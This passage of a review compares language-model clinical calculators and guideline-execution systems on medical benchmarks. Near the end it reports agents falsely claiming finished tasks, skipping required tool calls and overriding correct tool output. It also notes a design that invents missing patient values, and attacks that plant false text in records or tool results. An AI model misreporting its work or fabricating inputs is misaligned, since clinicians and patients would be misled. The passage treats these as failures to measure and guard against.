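| GPT-4o, point scores | 43.1% | 62.2% | 51.0% |

MedRaC helps most with equations, and it brings a small model close to much larger ones. For point scores, the two stronger models did better with a worked example than with MedRaC. Deciding whether a phrase in the note earns a point is harder than adding up the points, and a worked example shows the model how to decide, which a formula and an interpreter do not. Over all 940 cases, GPT-4o scored only 2.5 percentage points higher with MedRaC (59.6%) than with the worked example (57.1%).

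### Formulas that are out of date

A reference value can be free of errors and still come from a formula that doctors should no longer use. Of the 16 formulas that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues flagged, a guideline has replaced four, and three others have newer versions that no guideline requires. Another four have disputed coefficients, and four carry warnings about when to use them. The remaining formula, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, has been replaced only in Europe. One person checked the formulas, and the team calls the result preliminary.

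The MDRD equation for kidney function, one of the four that a guideline has replaced, multiplies the result by 1.212 if the patient is Black. In 2021 an American task force recommended an equation without race and asked laboratories to stop reporting results adjusted for race. The race term can hide kidney disease by raising a Black patient's result from, for example, 50 to 60.6, just above the threshold of 60 below which doctors start to suspect chronic kidney disease. MedCalc-Bench gives no credit to a model that leaves out the race term for such a patient.

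A commonly used formula can also make an estimate worse. Much of the calcium in blood is bound to albumin, so doctors often adjust the calcium level of patients with low albumin. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues cite a study of 22,658 patients in Alberta that compared this adjustment with a direct measurement of the unbound calcium. The adjusted value classified 63.0% of patients correctly, and the unadjusted value 74.5%. Even a calculator that performed the adjustment perfectly would therefore have misclassified more of these patients than the unadjusted value did.

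The auditors do not always agree on how to handle old formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe replaced MELD-Na with its successor, MELD 3.0, in his corrected code. The American transplant system made the same change in July 2023, but MELD-Na is still used elsewhere, so the right version depends on the hospital. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues suggest that every calculator should take the source and version of its formula as an explicit input, whether a person or a model is using it.

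## Tests of treatment guidelines run as code

Many recommendations in treatment guidelines have the form "if these facts hold, offer this treatment", which a program can follow just as it follows a scoring rule. But a program that follows one wrong branch will select a treatment meant for a different kind of patient, and a 5% tolerance cannot allow for that kind of error.

### From guideline to decision graph

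*Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* describes how experts usually publish a guideline as text, which clinicians and programmers later translate into rules. The rules often form a decision graph. Each node tests a fact about the patient, each branch represents a possible answer, and each end point holds one or more recommendations. A program called an executor starts at the first node, looks up the fact, follows the matching branch, and repeats this until it reaches an end point.

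A language model can also walk the graph itself. Li, Shi and Meng (2023), in *MedDM*, turned guideline flowcharts into 1,202 decision trees for this purpose. *MedGuideX* (2026) converts guidelines into executable functions but uses them to train a model, not to make the decision. In MedDEx, the system of Lu and colleagues, code makes the decision in the two middle steps:

facts, evidence = Read(record, conditions)

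state = facts + Derive(evidence)

options = Walk(graph, state)

plan = Write(record, state, guideline text for the options)

One case is a patient with lung cancer from whom surgeons removed a 1.8 cm tumour. One of two lymph nodes from the root of the lung contained cancer, and the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene that certain drugs target. The model extracts these facts, and the code derives the stage in the TNM system, which grades the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). The tumour's size gives T1b, the positive node gives N1, and the absence of distant spread gives M0.

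The code then goes through nine treatment scenarios in order and takes the first that fits.

| Order | Scenario | Entry condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced, treatable mutation, later treatment | M1, mutation, cancer has progressed after treatment |
| 2 | Advanced, treatable mutation, first treatment | M1, mutation |
| 3 | Few metastases | M1, at most five lesions, first treatment |
| 4 | Advanced, no such mutation, later treatment | M1, cancer has progressed after treatment |
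| 5 | Advanced, no such mutation, first treatment | M1 |
| 6 | After surgery | M0, curative surgery done |
| 7 | Locally advanced, inoperable | M0, N3 |
| 8 | Possibly operable | M0, and N2 or T3 or T4 |
| 9 | Operable | M0, all others |

This patient fits scenario 6. The model receives the guideline text for treatment after surgery and recommends at least three years of osimertinib, a drug that targets EGFR, which matches the clinicians' plan. If the model had missed the operation, the same code would have selected scenario 9, which is for tumours that have not been removed.

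### Who wrote the rules

Two AI coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the rule code for MedDEx. Lu and colleagues checked the code's structure, tested it on examples from the guidelines, compared it with the source documents and froze it before the evaluation. They note that these checks are not independent clinical validation. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* describes a similar approach for British guidelines, in which language models write a logic program and a solver applies it to the patient's facts.

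MedDEx's nine scenarios cover only a small part of a cancer guideline. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), a language model converted an American lung cancer guideline into a tree with 3,302 nodes, but no clinical expert checked the tree. MedDEx needs few rules for lung cancer because its code chooses only the scenario. Its language model then chooses the drugs, using the guideline text for that scenario.

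### Three test sets

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on American decision trees for 17 types of cancer. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a second test set, MEGA-CDP. GPT-5.2 converted Chinese and English guidelines into trees, and the test uses 7,458 cases from 440 of them.

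In both sets, language models wrote each patient description to fit a chosen path through a tree, and the end of the path is the reference answer. MedDEx runs the same trees. A high score therefore shows that the model read the invented case correctly and the code took the intended path, but not that the tree represents the guideline correctly. Some questions may also be too easy. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the question includes the plan to give arsenic trioxide for six cycles, and the correct option for consolidation treatment is "Arsenic trioxide consolidation".

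The third set, LungCURE, has 1,000 real lung cancer cases from China, in Chinese and English. Lu and colleagues say the treating clinicians wrote its reference plans. But Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), who built the set, report in *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment* that senior clinicians produced the plans from the stage and other structured facts, strictly following the guidelines. The reference plans therefore favour a system that keeps to the guidelines, even though the patients are real.

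### MedDEx against models that follow the guideline themselves

The team compared MedDEx with six methods in which the language model follows the guideline itself. The simplest is a single prompt. MedAgents and MDAgents have several copies of the model discuss the case as specialists, and the others add retrieval, planning or self-criticism. Every method received the same guideline material and used the same base model. These are the results for the single prompt and the strongest competitors with Qwen3-8B:

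| Method | MedGUIDE: right option | Model calls | Seconds | MEGA-CDP: agreement with conclusion | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68.77% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 83.17% | 1.0 | 49.7 |
| MedAgents | 69.36% | 20.7 | 152.3 | 77.15% | 20.5 | 211.1 |
| MA-RAG (repeated retrieval) | 69.27% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 83.71% | 5.9 | 164.9 |
| MedDEx | 69.70% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 96.29% | 2.3 | 15.0 |

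On MEGA-CDP, conclusions reached with the rules disagreed with the reference less than a quarter as often as those from the single prompt. Agreement improved by a similar amount with Llama 3.1 8B, from 74.31% to 92.24%. The score for the path to the conclusion rose much less, from 77.60% to 80.74% with Qwen3-8B. The code must have followed the right path in most cases to reach so many right conclusions, so the low path score is probably due more to how a judge model compares the wording of the steps than to wrong paths.

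On MedGUIDE, MedDEx scored less than one point higher than the single prompt. The rules there often leave several options open, and the language model has to choose among them. MedDEx reached the same accuracy as MedAgents with a tenth of the model calls, but the single prompt did almost as well with one call.

Lu and colleagues tested only three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, some of them much larger, on MEGA-CDP with the guideline text in the prompt. Qwen3-235B chose the right final decision most often, in 75.81% of cases, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 75.38%. Much larger models therefore also make many mistakes when they follow a guideline themselves. Nobody has tested those models with the rules. Chen and colleagues' figures are not comparable with the 96.29% for MedDEx because the two teams scored the answers differently. Qwen3-8B,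 which both teams tested, got 60.94% in one study and 83.17% in the other.

### Staging real patients

On LungCURE, MedDEx was the best method at staging, but it still got most stages wrong. The table gives the share of stages that were exactly right in Chinese and English. LCAgent, the system Hao's team published with LungCURE, also uses rules.

| Base model | Single prompt | LCAgent | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
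| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% / 2.2% | 12.4% / 10.2% | 24.4% / 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% / 3.4% | 22.1% / 18.3% | 30.3% / 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 2.3% | 18.2% / 23.1% |

A stage counts as exact only if all three letters are right. With Qwen2.5-7B in English, MedDEx got T right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. If the errors were independent, all three would be right in

0.525 × 0.708 × 0.674 ≈ 0.25

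of cases, close to the actual 26.9%. The code applies fixed staging rules, so most of the errors probably come from the small model's reading of the record.

Hao and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, stage a subset of the cases from images of the documents, without any rules. It was right in 61.5% of cases in Chinese and 58.9% in English, about twice the best MedDEx result. For staging, the size of the model seems to matter more than the rules, although LCAgent raised this model's accuracy to 66.3% in Chinese and 69.2% in English.

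### LCAgent's rules and results

The code does less in LCAgent than in MedDEx. The language model assigns T, N and M in three separate prompts, and the code combines them into an overall stage, such as IIIA. If a finding is uncertain, such as a suspicious node that nobody has biopsied, the code also lists the stages the patient might have. A script then selects the treatment scenario, and the model writes a plan from the guideline text for that scenario.

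A judge model rated the similarity of each system's treatment plan to the reference plan from 0 to 5. With Qwen3-8B on the Chinese records, LCAgent's resulting score was higher than MedDEx's, at 65.6% against 60.9% when both systems received the correct stage and 57.4% against 53.9% when they had to work it out. MedDEx scored higher in the other ten comparisons. On the same Chinese records, MedDEx had higher drug precision (the share of recommended drugs that are also in the reference plan), at 68.6% against 46.5% when both had the correct stage.

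With three large models (Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2), LCAgent improved staging and drug precision in both Chinese and English. Plan agreement rose in all twelve Chinese comparisons but fell in ten of the twelve English ones. In English, agreement for Qwen3.5-397B working from images with the correct stage dropped from 39.4% to 12.9%. Hao and colleagues mention only that the gains were larger in Chinese. A fault in the English prompts or the scoring could explain why plans with more of the right drugs scored lower on agreement, but the researchers did not test this.

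### The same facts, with the model or the code deciding

MedDEx differs from the single prompt in several ways, so to isolate the decision, Lu and colleagues gave a language model and the executor the same patient facts and the correct stage, and had each choose one of the nine scenarios. They gradually added more help to the model's prompt.

| Who chose the scenario | All patients | No distant spread | Distant spread |
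|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the list of scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Model with the entry rules added | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Model that also reasons in text | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Model that also has nine worked examples | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Code | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The code was 20 points better than the best prompt, even though that prompt contained the entry rules word for word. Almost all of the difference came from patients with distant spread, for whom the order of the checks matters most. When the model reasoned in text, it chose the right broader group of scenarios as often as the code did (94.2%), so it mainly confused neighbouring scenarios.

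The code scored below 100% partly because a keyword program extracted the reference from the clinicians' plans. The model's weakness may also depend on its size. It is easily confused, since it got much worse when shown nine worked examples, and a frontier model might follow nine ordered rules without difficulty. On MedCalc-Bench, GPT-5.2-Thinking could apply a calculator given in its prompt in most of the cases that a cheaper model had failed.

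The team also removed parts of MedDEx one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B and the English records:

- Without the code that derives the stage, exact staging fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but plan agreement fell by only 1.3 points. Many staging errors don't change the scenario.
- With the model choosing the scenario, plan agreement fell by 4.7 points when the stage was given.
- With the text of all nine scenarios in the prompt, it fell by 15.7 points.

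The last two results show that narrowing down the guideline text accounts for 11 of the 15.7 points, whether the model or the code does it. Having the code do it adds the other 4.7.

The form of the inputs affects the executor even more. With typed fields and a computed stage, it chose the same scenario as the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases. When it ran the same rules on a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model, agreement fell to 24.7%.

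### Emergency decision rules

Doctors in emergency departments use short decision rules to judge whether an injured patient needs a scan. In *CDR-Agent*, Xiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 15 such rules for trauma in Python. Their system selects the rules whose descriptions are unusually similar in meaning to the clinical note. GPT-4o then extracts the inputs, and the scripts run. In the baseline, GPT-4o received the note and all the rules in one prompt.

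The team used 400 synthetic notes about injured children and 144 notes from hospital records, exam questions and another public collection. In the table, sensitivity is the share of positive cases in which the rule recommended a scan, and specificity is the share of negative cases in which it did not.

| | Synthetic: GPT-4o alone | Synthetic: CDR-Agent | Collected notes: GPT-4o alone | Collected notes: CDR-Agent |
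|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right rules selected | 42.0% | 98.3% | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 68.3% |
| Specificity | 70.8% | 68.7% | 65.2% | 98.3% |
| Seconds per note | 4.12 | 1.22 | 8.70 | 1.16 |

CDR-Agent was faster on both sets and far better on the synthetic notes, which leave nothing out. On the collected notes, it selected exactly the right rules only about half the time and failed to recommend nearly a third of the scans. Those notes count as positive if GPT-4o inferred from them that the patient had the scan, so some of the scans CDR-Agent didn't recommend may have been unnecessary.

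Xiang and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to missing information, but the effect of missing information depends on their code. The NEXUS rule for neck injuries recommends imaging if any of five findings is present, such as tenderness along the spine or intoxication. The script sets every finding that the note does not mention to "false". If the note mentions none of them, the script returns "Imaging not necessary", even though nobody may have examined the patient's neck. The team chose this default to avoid false alarms and suggests that in practice a clinician would fill the gaps. Vera Zúñiga's separate value for "unknown" would be safer, because the code could rule out a scan only after someone had recorded all five findings as absent.

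### When guidelines contradict each other

A program can follow one guideline perfectly and still give advice that another forbids. Xie and Du (2026) built a system that looks for such conflicts, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*. They used 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys.

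A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, translates each recommendation into a condition and an action. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then examines the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if

1. some patient could meet both conditions, and
2. one rule allows a drug that the other prohibits.

For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with diabetes and moderately reduced kidney function, and another prohibits it for people with symptoms of low blood pressure. Each rule makes sense alone, but they conflict for a patient who meets both conditions. After correcting the translated rules by hand, Xie and Du found 2,442 conflicts of this kind, where two rules apply to overlapping groups of patients. Only 37 pairs of rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients.

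On a test set of 226 pairs of rules, the fully automatic system detected conflicts with an F1 score of 0.861. GPT-5, given the rules without a solver, scored 0.298 because it found only 18.6% of the conflicts. The comparison somewhat favours the system because the test pairs came from its own output, which experts then corrected, so a conflict the system never detected could not enter the test. Only 20 of the 97 conflicts in the test were overlapping conflicts, although these are by far the most common kind.

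The translation is the weak point. One of the two researchers checked 565 translated rules and found about 20% wrong. More than half of the errors came from missing context. For example, recommendations in a chapter on type 2 diabetes often don't repeat that the patient has diabetes, so the translated rules applied to everyone. If errors were independent, both rules in a pair would be right only 64% of the time (0.801²). The system still found 90% of the conflicts in the test, probably because a rule that is too broad usually overlaps with the one it contradicts.

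Chen and colleagues report a much lower error rate for MEGA-CDP, finding problems in fewer than 0.5% of the decision paths they checked. But they looked for contradictions and unsupported logic, using a language model for part of the work, whereas Xie and Du counted any departure from the meaning of the original text as an error.

### Judgement terms and exceptions

A common objection to coding guidelines is that they depend on judgement, which is partly true of the leukaemia guideline behind the arsenic trioxide question. The guideline defines an early relapse as one within six months, which a program can check from two dates. But doctors decide whether the patient is a candidate for a transplant, based on age, other illnesses and general condition.

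The test sets provide little evidence of how well code handles such terms. Li and colleagues left out decision trees with loops or ambiguous end points, and Chen and colleagues had each case written to lead to a single outcome. Loops are common in real treatment, where a doctor tries a drug, checks the response and returns to an earlier decision.

In some cases, MedDEx's code replaces a term that requires judgement with a fixed criterion. For example, it treats a lung tumour without distant spread as possibly operable if it is N2, T3 or T4, although whether surgeons can remove it also depends on its location and the patient's fitness. In the other two test sets, the language model judges whether each condition holds and passes the answer to the code.

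Code can, however, return several options instead of a single answer. An end point in MedDEx can hold a set of permitted options, and the model or a doctor chooses among them. The same leukaemia guideline recommends arsenic trioxide with or without each of two other drugs, so a program could return those four combinations and exclude everything else. This keeps forbidden treatments out of the plan as long as the extracted facts are right. It does not help with choosing among the permitted options, as the small margin on MedGUIDE suggests.

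Exceptions work in a similar way if someone has written them down. For the patient with reduced kidney function and low blood pressure, the solver can show that the two recommendations conflict. It has no basis for ranking kidney protection above avoiding a fall in blood pressure, so Xie and Du have the system flag the conflict and let clinicians decide which takes priority.

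## Tests in which the agent chooses the calculator and finds the data

Most of the tests so far name the calculator in the question and put the patient's note in the prompt. On a ward, a doctor has to decide which score would help and then find the values in the hospital's records. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an example of each situation. The usual test question is to calculate the patient's creatinine clearance in mL/min with the Cockcroft-Gault equation. The paper's own example is a request to assess someone with chest pain and breathlessness, including how ill the patient is, how high the risk of a coronary event is, whether to treat invasively, and what the contrast dye might do to the kidneys. The expected answer has four scores (NEWS2, HEART Pathway, GRACE and Mehran), none of which the request names.

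When a test names the calculator, the chance of a correct result no longer depends on C, the choice of calculator. Naming it also makes extraction easier, because it specifies which values the model must find and in which units. Supplying a note helps too, because test builders usually match each note to calculators whose inputs it contains.

### Choosing among calculators

Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested the choice of calculator separately, with 1,009 multiple-choice questions on 35 calculators. They gave the full set to nine models and 100 of the questions to two medical trainees. On those 100, the best model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 66.0% and the trainees averaged 79.5%. One trainee scored 90% and the other 69%, so most of the human lead comes from one person. On the full set, o1 scored 75.4%, which suggests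 that the shared questions were harder than average.

Comprehension mistakes accounted for 49.3% of the best models' errors, while gaps in their knowledge of the calculators accounted for only 7.1%. A library with good descriptions can fill the gaps in knowledge but can't help much when the model has misread the case. Choosing the right calculator also depends on how much the question reveals about which one is needed. GPT-4 usually found the intended calculator for the detailed questions in *AgentMD*, whereas CDR-Agent often missed the exact set of rules for its collected notes.

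### Unit conversion as a separate tool call

Several of the *MedMCP-Calc* researchers had earlier tested the choice of calculator and the calculation together in *MeNTi* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). For the test set, CalcQA, doctors chose a calculator for each of 100 real cases from China and recorded the result. The agent, also called MeNTi, has 44 calculators and 237 unit converters.

MeNTi uses nested calls, in which one tool supplies an input for another. The language model copies each value with the unit given in the record and is not allowed to convert it itself. If the calculator needs a different unit, the agent finds a converter, runs it and enters the result in the calculator. For example, a creatinine of 124 µmol/L would reach the Cockcroft-Gault code as 1.4 mg/dL.

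| GPT-4o (2024) on CalcQA | Reasoning in text | MeNTi |
|---|---|---|
| Right calculator | 86% | 86% |
| Inputs correct | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Inputs needing conversion correct | 22.4% | 69.4% |
| Result correct | 22% | 49% |

The agent's gain came from conversion and calculation. It was no better at choosing the calculator, and it extracted slightly fewer inputs correctly overall. The tools alone did not produce this gain. When GPT-4o used the same toolkit through CRAFT, a general tool-using method, it chose the right calculator in only 28% of cases and got 19% of the results right, fewer than without any tools.

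A result counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the doctors' answer. *MeNTi* also reports 68% within 1.5 and 77% within 2.5, and takes this as a sign that the inexact results are still useful. These wider margins are too generous for a point score, since a CHA₂DS₂-VASc of 1 instead of 2 can change the treatment. In one of the reported errors, the model added a point by counting rheumatic heart disease as heart failure.

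MeNTi's published instructions also require the model to fill in missing values at random rather than leave a field empty. The calculator then returns an exact result based partly on invented patient data.

### A large library with a reviewer

*RiskAgent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger library, with 387 risk calculators from MDCalc. One language model agent chooses the calculator, another fills in the inputs and runs it, and a third reviews the steps and can have either of them try again. With Llama 3 8B, a small model, the system correctly answered 76.3% of the numerical questions in the team's own test set. Without tools, o1 scored 58.8% and GPT-4o scored 38.4%.

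The system chose the right tool for 97.9% of these questions, but its accuracy in reading the inputs was only 71.2%. Choosing the tool was probably easier than it would be in practice. GPT-4o wrote the cases by picking random values for each calculator's fields, so each case describes just what one calculator needs, and at least some questions name the score. Removing the reviewer, which checked the steps, lowered overall accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, to 65.6%.

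Liu and colleagues also tried their method on MedCalc-Bench, where it raised GPT-4o's score from 46.1% to 67.7%. For dosage conversions it doubled from 47.5% to 95.0%, but for disease severity scores it rose only from 22.5% to 37.5%. This fits the earlier finding that fixed code helps least where the inputs require clinical judgment.

### Several calculators for one patient

MedCalc-Pro, a test set published by Zhao and colleagues in July 2026, has 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. In 1,048 cases, the question names the one calculator needed. Another 1,158 cases need several calculators, and the request states only a clinical goal. The last 62 have nested calculators, where one score is an input to another. APACHE II, for example, adds 15 minus the Glasgow Coma Scale score, which measures consciousness from 3 to 15 points, to its total. If the agent calculates a coma score of 10 instead of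 13, the APACHE II total is 3 points too high, even if everything else is right.

To limit the spread of such errors, the team's agent checks every set of inputs before a calculator runs:

1. Is every required input there?
2. Does each value have the right type, such as a number or yes/no?
3. Is each choice among the permitted options?
4. Does the unit match?
5. Do the values agree with the text of the note?

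If a check fails, the agent gets the error message and extracts the inputs again. It also runs the inner calculator first and passes on its result. The comparison below is with ReAct, a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Both the agent and ReAct used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that anyone can download.

| Type of case | Measure | ReAct | Agent with checks |
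|---|---|---|---|
| One named calculator | Choice (F1) | 79.5% | 99.6% |
| | Final score correct | 55.1% | 80.2% |
| Several calculators | Choice (F1) | 54.3% | 60.0% |
| | Final score correct | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| Nested calculators | Choice (F1) | 80.6% | 87.2% |
| | Final score correct | 11.7% | 75.8% |

Agents chose the calculator almost perfectly when the task named it, but F1 dropped to 60% when the task gave only a clinical goal. MedRaC, Wang and colleagues' formula-search pipeline, did worst here because its search depends on the calculator's name. It got at most 14.5% of scores right in cases with several calculators and none right in the nested cases.

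On the nested cases, ReAct got 77.4% of the inner scores right but only 11.7% of the final ones, so it rarely carried a correct inner score through to a correct total. Without the five checks, the new agent's accuracy on those cases fell from 75.8% to 64.5%, a difference of only seven patients (47 against 40 of 62). In cases with several calculators, a much larger sample, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 53.4%.

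The checks catch a missing value or a wrong unit more easily than a plausible wrong value, as the remaining errors show. With one named calculator, nearly all were wrong values, options or units. With several calculators, 883 of the 1,120 errors listed were missing, wrong or unnecessary calculators. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because the reference list for most of these cases contains only the calculators that MedCalc-Bench happened to pair with the note. A sensible extra score therefore counts as an error.

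The agent was less accurate on calculators with more inputs, as expected, since each input is another chance for an extraction error. It got 68.9% of scores right for calculators with up to three inputs, 54.0% for those with four to seven, and 42.8% for those with eight or more.

### Searching a hospital database

In all these tests, the agent still receives a note. *MedMCP-Calc* instead gives it a database formatted like a hospital's electronic records. The database's nine tables include 49,419 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised hospital records. GPT-5 invented further patients for the 118 tasks, and people checked the tasks and answers. The agent can query the database in SQL (the standard language for databases), search the web and run Python. It connects to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to other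 software. It has no ready-made calculators, so it must recall each formula or look it up.

Zhu and colleagues use four measures, each averaged over the tasks:

- Task fulfillment is the share of tasks that end with a valid answer, whether right or wrong.
- Calculator selection is the share of the required calculators that the agent chose.
- Evidence acquisition is the share of the required patient data that it retrieved.
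- Quantitative precision is the share of calculators with a correct result. The formula in the appendix divides by the number of calculators required, although the main text says the number the agent used.

Nearly all of the 23 models completed at least 96% of the tasks, so the other measures are more informative. The last column of the table gives the average number of times a model ran Python per task.

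| Model | Calculators selected | Data retrieved | Results correct | Python runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 53.9% | 27.8% | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.9% | 50.1% | 15.6% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 19.3% | 1.0% | 3.41 |

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, got a third of the required results right. It came out in November 2025, and none of the models tested is from 2026, so current ones would probably score higher. Vera Zúñiga's agent, which ran on the newer Claude Opus 5.5, was almost always right, but it had a note and finished calculators, so its result is weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 would do if it had to search a database for itself.

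The selection measure does not penalise extra calculators. GPT-5 added 3.3 per task that were not on the reference list, while most other models added one or two. GPT-5 also drafted the reference lists, which people then reviewed, so the lists may leave out other reasonable ways to assess a patient.

### What went wrong in one case

One task concerns a 58-year-old man in intensive care with severe pneumonia. The request describes his failing lungs and asks for "proper calculations", and the reference answer has ten of them. GPT-5 identified five of the ten and got two right:

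oxygen in the blood / share of oxygen in the air he breathes = 68 / 0.80 = 85

alveolar-arterial gradient = 0.80 × (760 − 47) − 54 / 0.8 − 68 = 434.9 mmHg

The gradient compares the oxygen in the lungs with the oxygen in the blood. A third calculation, just as easy, divides the oxygen saturation of 91% by 0.80 to give 113.8. The saturation was in the table of vital signs, but GPT-5 reported that it could not find the value.

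The first query for the blood gases failed because the database used other names for them. GPT-5 changed the query and found them. It didn't find the ventilator settings, which were in free text, and it stopped after five steps although the test allowed 80. It left out four of the ten calculators.

GPT-5's written advice was still clinically appropriate. It recognised severe lung failure, recommended gentle ventilation and raised the option of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A doctor who read only this advice might not notice that eight of the ten results were missing or wrong.

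### Calculating without the tool

GPT-5 ran Python about seven times across all 118 tasks (0.06 times per task). Most other models used it less than once per task and rarely searched the web for a formula. Zhu and colleagues call this a "marked reluctance" to use tools for calculation, and link it to wrong formulas and arithmetic errors.

The table doesn't support a simple link between running Python and getting the right result. GPT-5 was almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran Python 28 times as often. Llama 3.1 70B ran it more than three times per task and got 1% of the results right. According to the team, arithmetic errors were relatively rare for GPT-5 and much more common in small models. A strong model apparently loses more accuracy by missing a calculator or an input than by doing the arithmetic in text. But if the model doesn't run a program, there is no code to inspect.

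The team then trained two small Qwen3 models, which they named CalcMate, to use the tools. The training data was 1,005 worked tasks with 9,097 calculations. GPT-5 wrote a plan for each task, and a larger Qwen3 model produced most of the steps. For every calculator, the examples show how to look up the rule on the web, inspect the database tables, query the patient's data and do the calculation in Python.

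| Model | Calculators selected | Data retrieved | Results correct | Python runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 0.13 |
| CalcMate-4B | 57.0% | 71.1% | 15.0% | 7.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9% | 23.9% | 6.0% | 0.93 |
| CalcMate-30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 8.21 |

CalcMate-30B retrieved more of the data than Claude Opus 4.5 and chose almost as many of the right calculators, but it got far fewer results right. Dividing the share of correct results by the share of right calculators chosen gives a rough success rate of about 51% for Opus 4.5 and 31% for CalcMate-30B. Training can teach a small model to look things up and run code, but the model still has to turn a rule from a web page into a correct program. A library of finished calculators would remove the need for that step, but the test did not include one.

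The training changed planning, searching and calculating together, so the improvement can't all be due to Python. CalcMate was also trained on the same kind of task, with calculators from the same pool, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

### Making the agent use the calculator

Unlike a pipeline, an agent can skip its calculator, and tests outside medicine suggest this is common. *MANTRA* (2026) checked whether agents followed written procedures. Required tool calls that the agent never made accounted for 58% of the failed checks, and for more than half with every model. A designer can make the call compulsory by having ordinary software run the calculator once its form is complete and reject any reply that contains a score without a matching run.

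The software should check whether the calculator ran instead of relying on the agent's account. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that help patients with tasks such as appointments and refills, Qwen3-Next-80B frequently reported that it had completed a task when no tool had run. The frontier models in the test never did this.

An agent may also run the tool and then report a different number. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined the wrong answers of four models on difficult mathematics problems. In every combination of model and problem set, the tool's output was right in at least 15% of the errors, but the model kept its own result. In a clinical system, a few lines of code can compare the number in the reply with the calculator's output. Printing the output directly and letting the model write only the text around it is simpler.

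Such a comparison can't detect a misleading output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested two wordings of the same tool responses, one of which left out important information. Agents claimed too much far more often with the incomplete wording. The models that checked their answers changed their verdict in most cases once they saw the full wording. The same could happen if a calculator returned a HEART score of 2 without stating that the troponin result was missing. The number in the reply would match the tool's output, so a checker would have no reason to object. A calculator should therefore return its assumptions with the result. Wu and colleagues had an agent build calculators that return the inputs used and a derivation, and implausible inputs trigger another extraction.

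### Asking for what is missing

If a required input is missing, an agent should ask for it or decline to calculate. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a general test of when agents should hold back, counts either response as correct. It counts a guess, a silent default, or a warning given after the action as a failure. By this standard, MeNTi's random values fail, and so does a program that scores an unmentioned finding as absent without saying so.

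A busy doctor would have little use for an agent that always asks for values, and GPT-5's failure to find an oxygen saturation shows that "not found" can mean the agent searched poorly. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests agents on patient records, deals with this by requiring evidence. When the record can't answer a question, an agent gets credit only if it declines to answer and its queries show why no answer is possible, so declining without running a query fails. A clinical agent could likewise show the doctor which tables it searched when it asks for a value.

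MedCalc-Pro doesn't test whether an agent can obtain missing information, because its cases contain everything needed and allow no follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues list this among its limitations, along with text that is cleaner than real records.

### False inputs

A correct program calculates exactly even when its inputs are false. If someone has altered the patient's note, the model may accurately extract a false value, and the program will calculate with it. An altered tool description could also lead the agent to choose the wrong calculator or unit.

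Adding agents doesn't necessarily help. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies medical systems in which several agents discuss a case, and points out that text planted in the patient record reaches all of them at once. Its proposed defence removes clinical judgments from the record if the patient's findings don't support them. This might prevent an unsupported diagnosis of heart failure from reaching a calculator. It would probably not catch a changed laboratory value, because laboratory values are among the findings the defence relies on.

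A false tool result can also make an agent less accurate than it would be with no tool. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study, gave four models an image-analysis tool that returned false findings. All four were less accurate than without the tool, by 5.6 to 75 percentage points, although the loss was statistically clear only for the two weakest models. The study didn't involve calculators, but an agent that receives a false score from a tampered calculator faces much the same problem. A hospital can reduce the risk by restricting who may change the calculators and their descriptions, and by taking laboratory values directly from the laboratory's system instead of from a note that many people can edit.

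## Studies on real patient records

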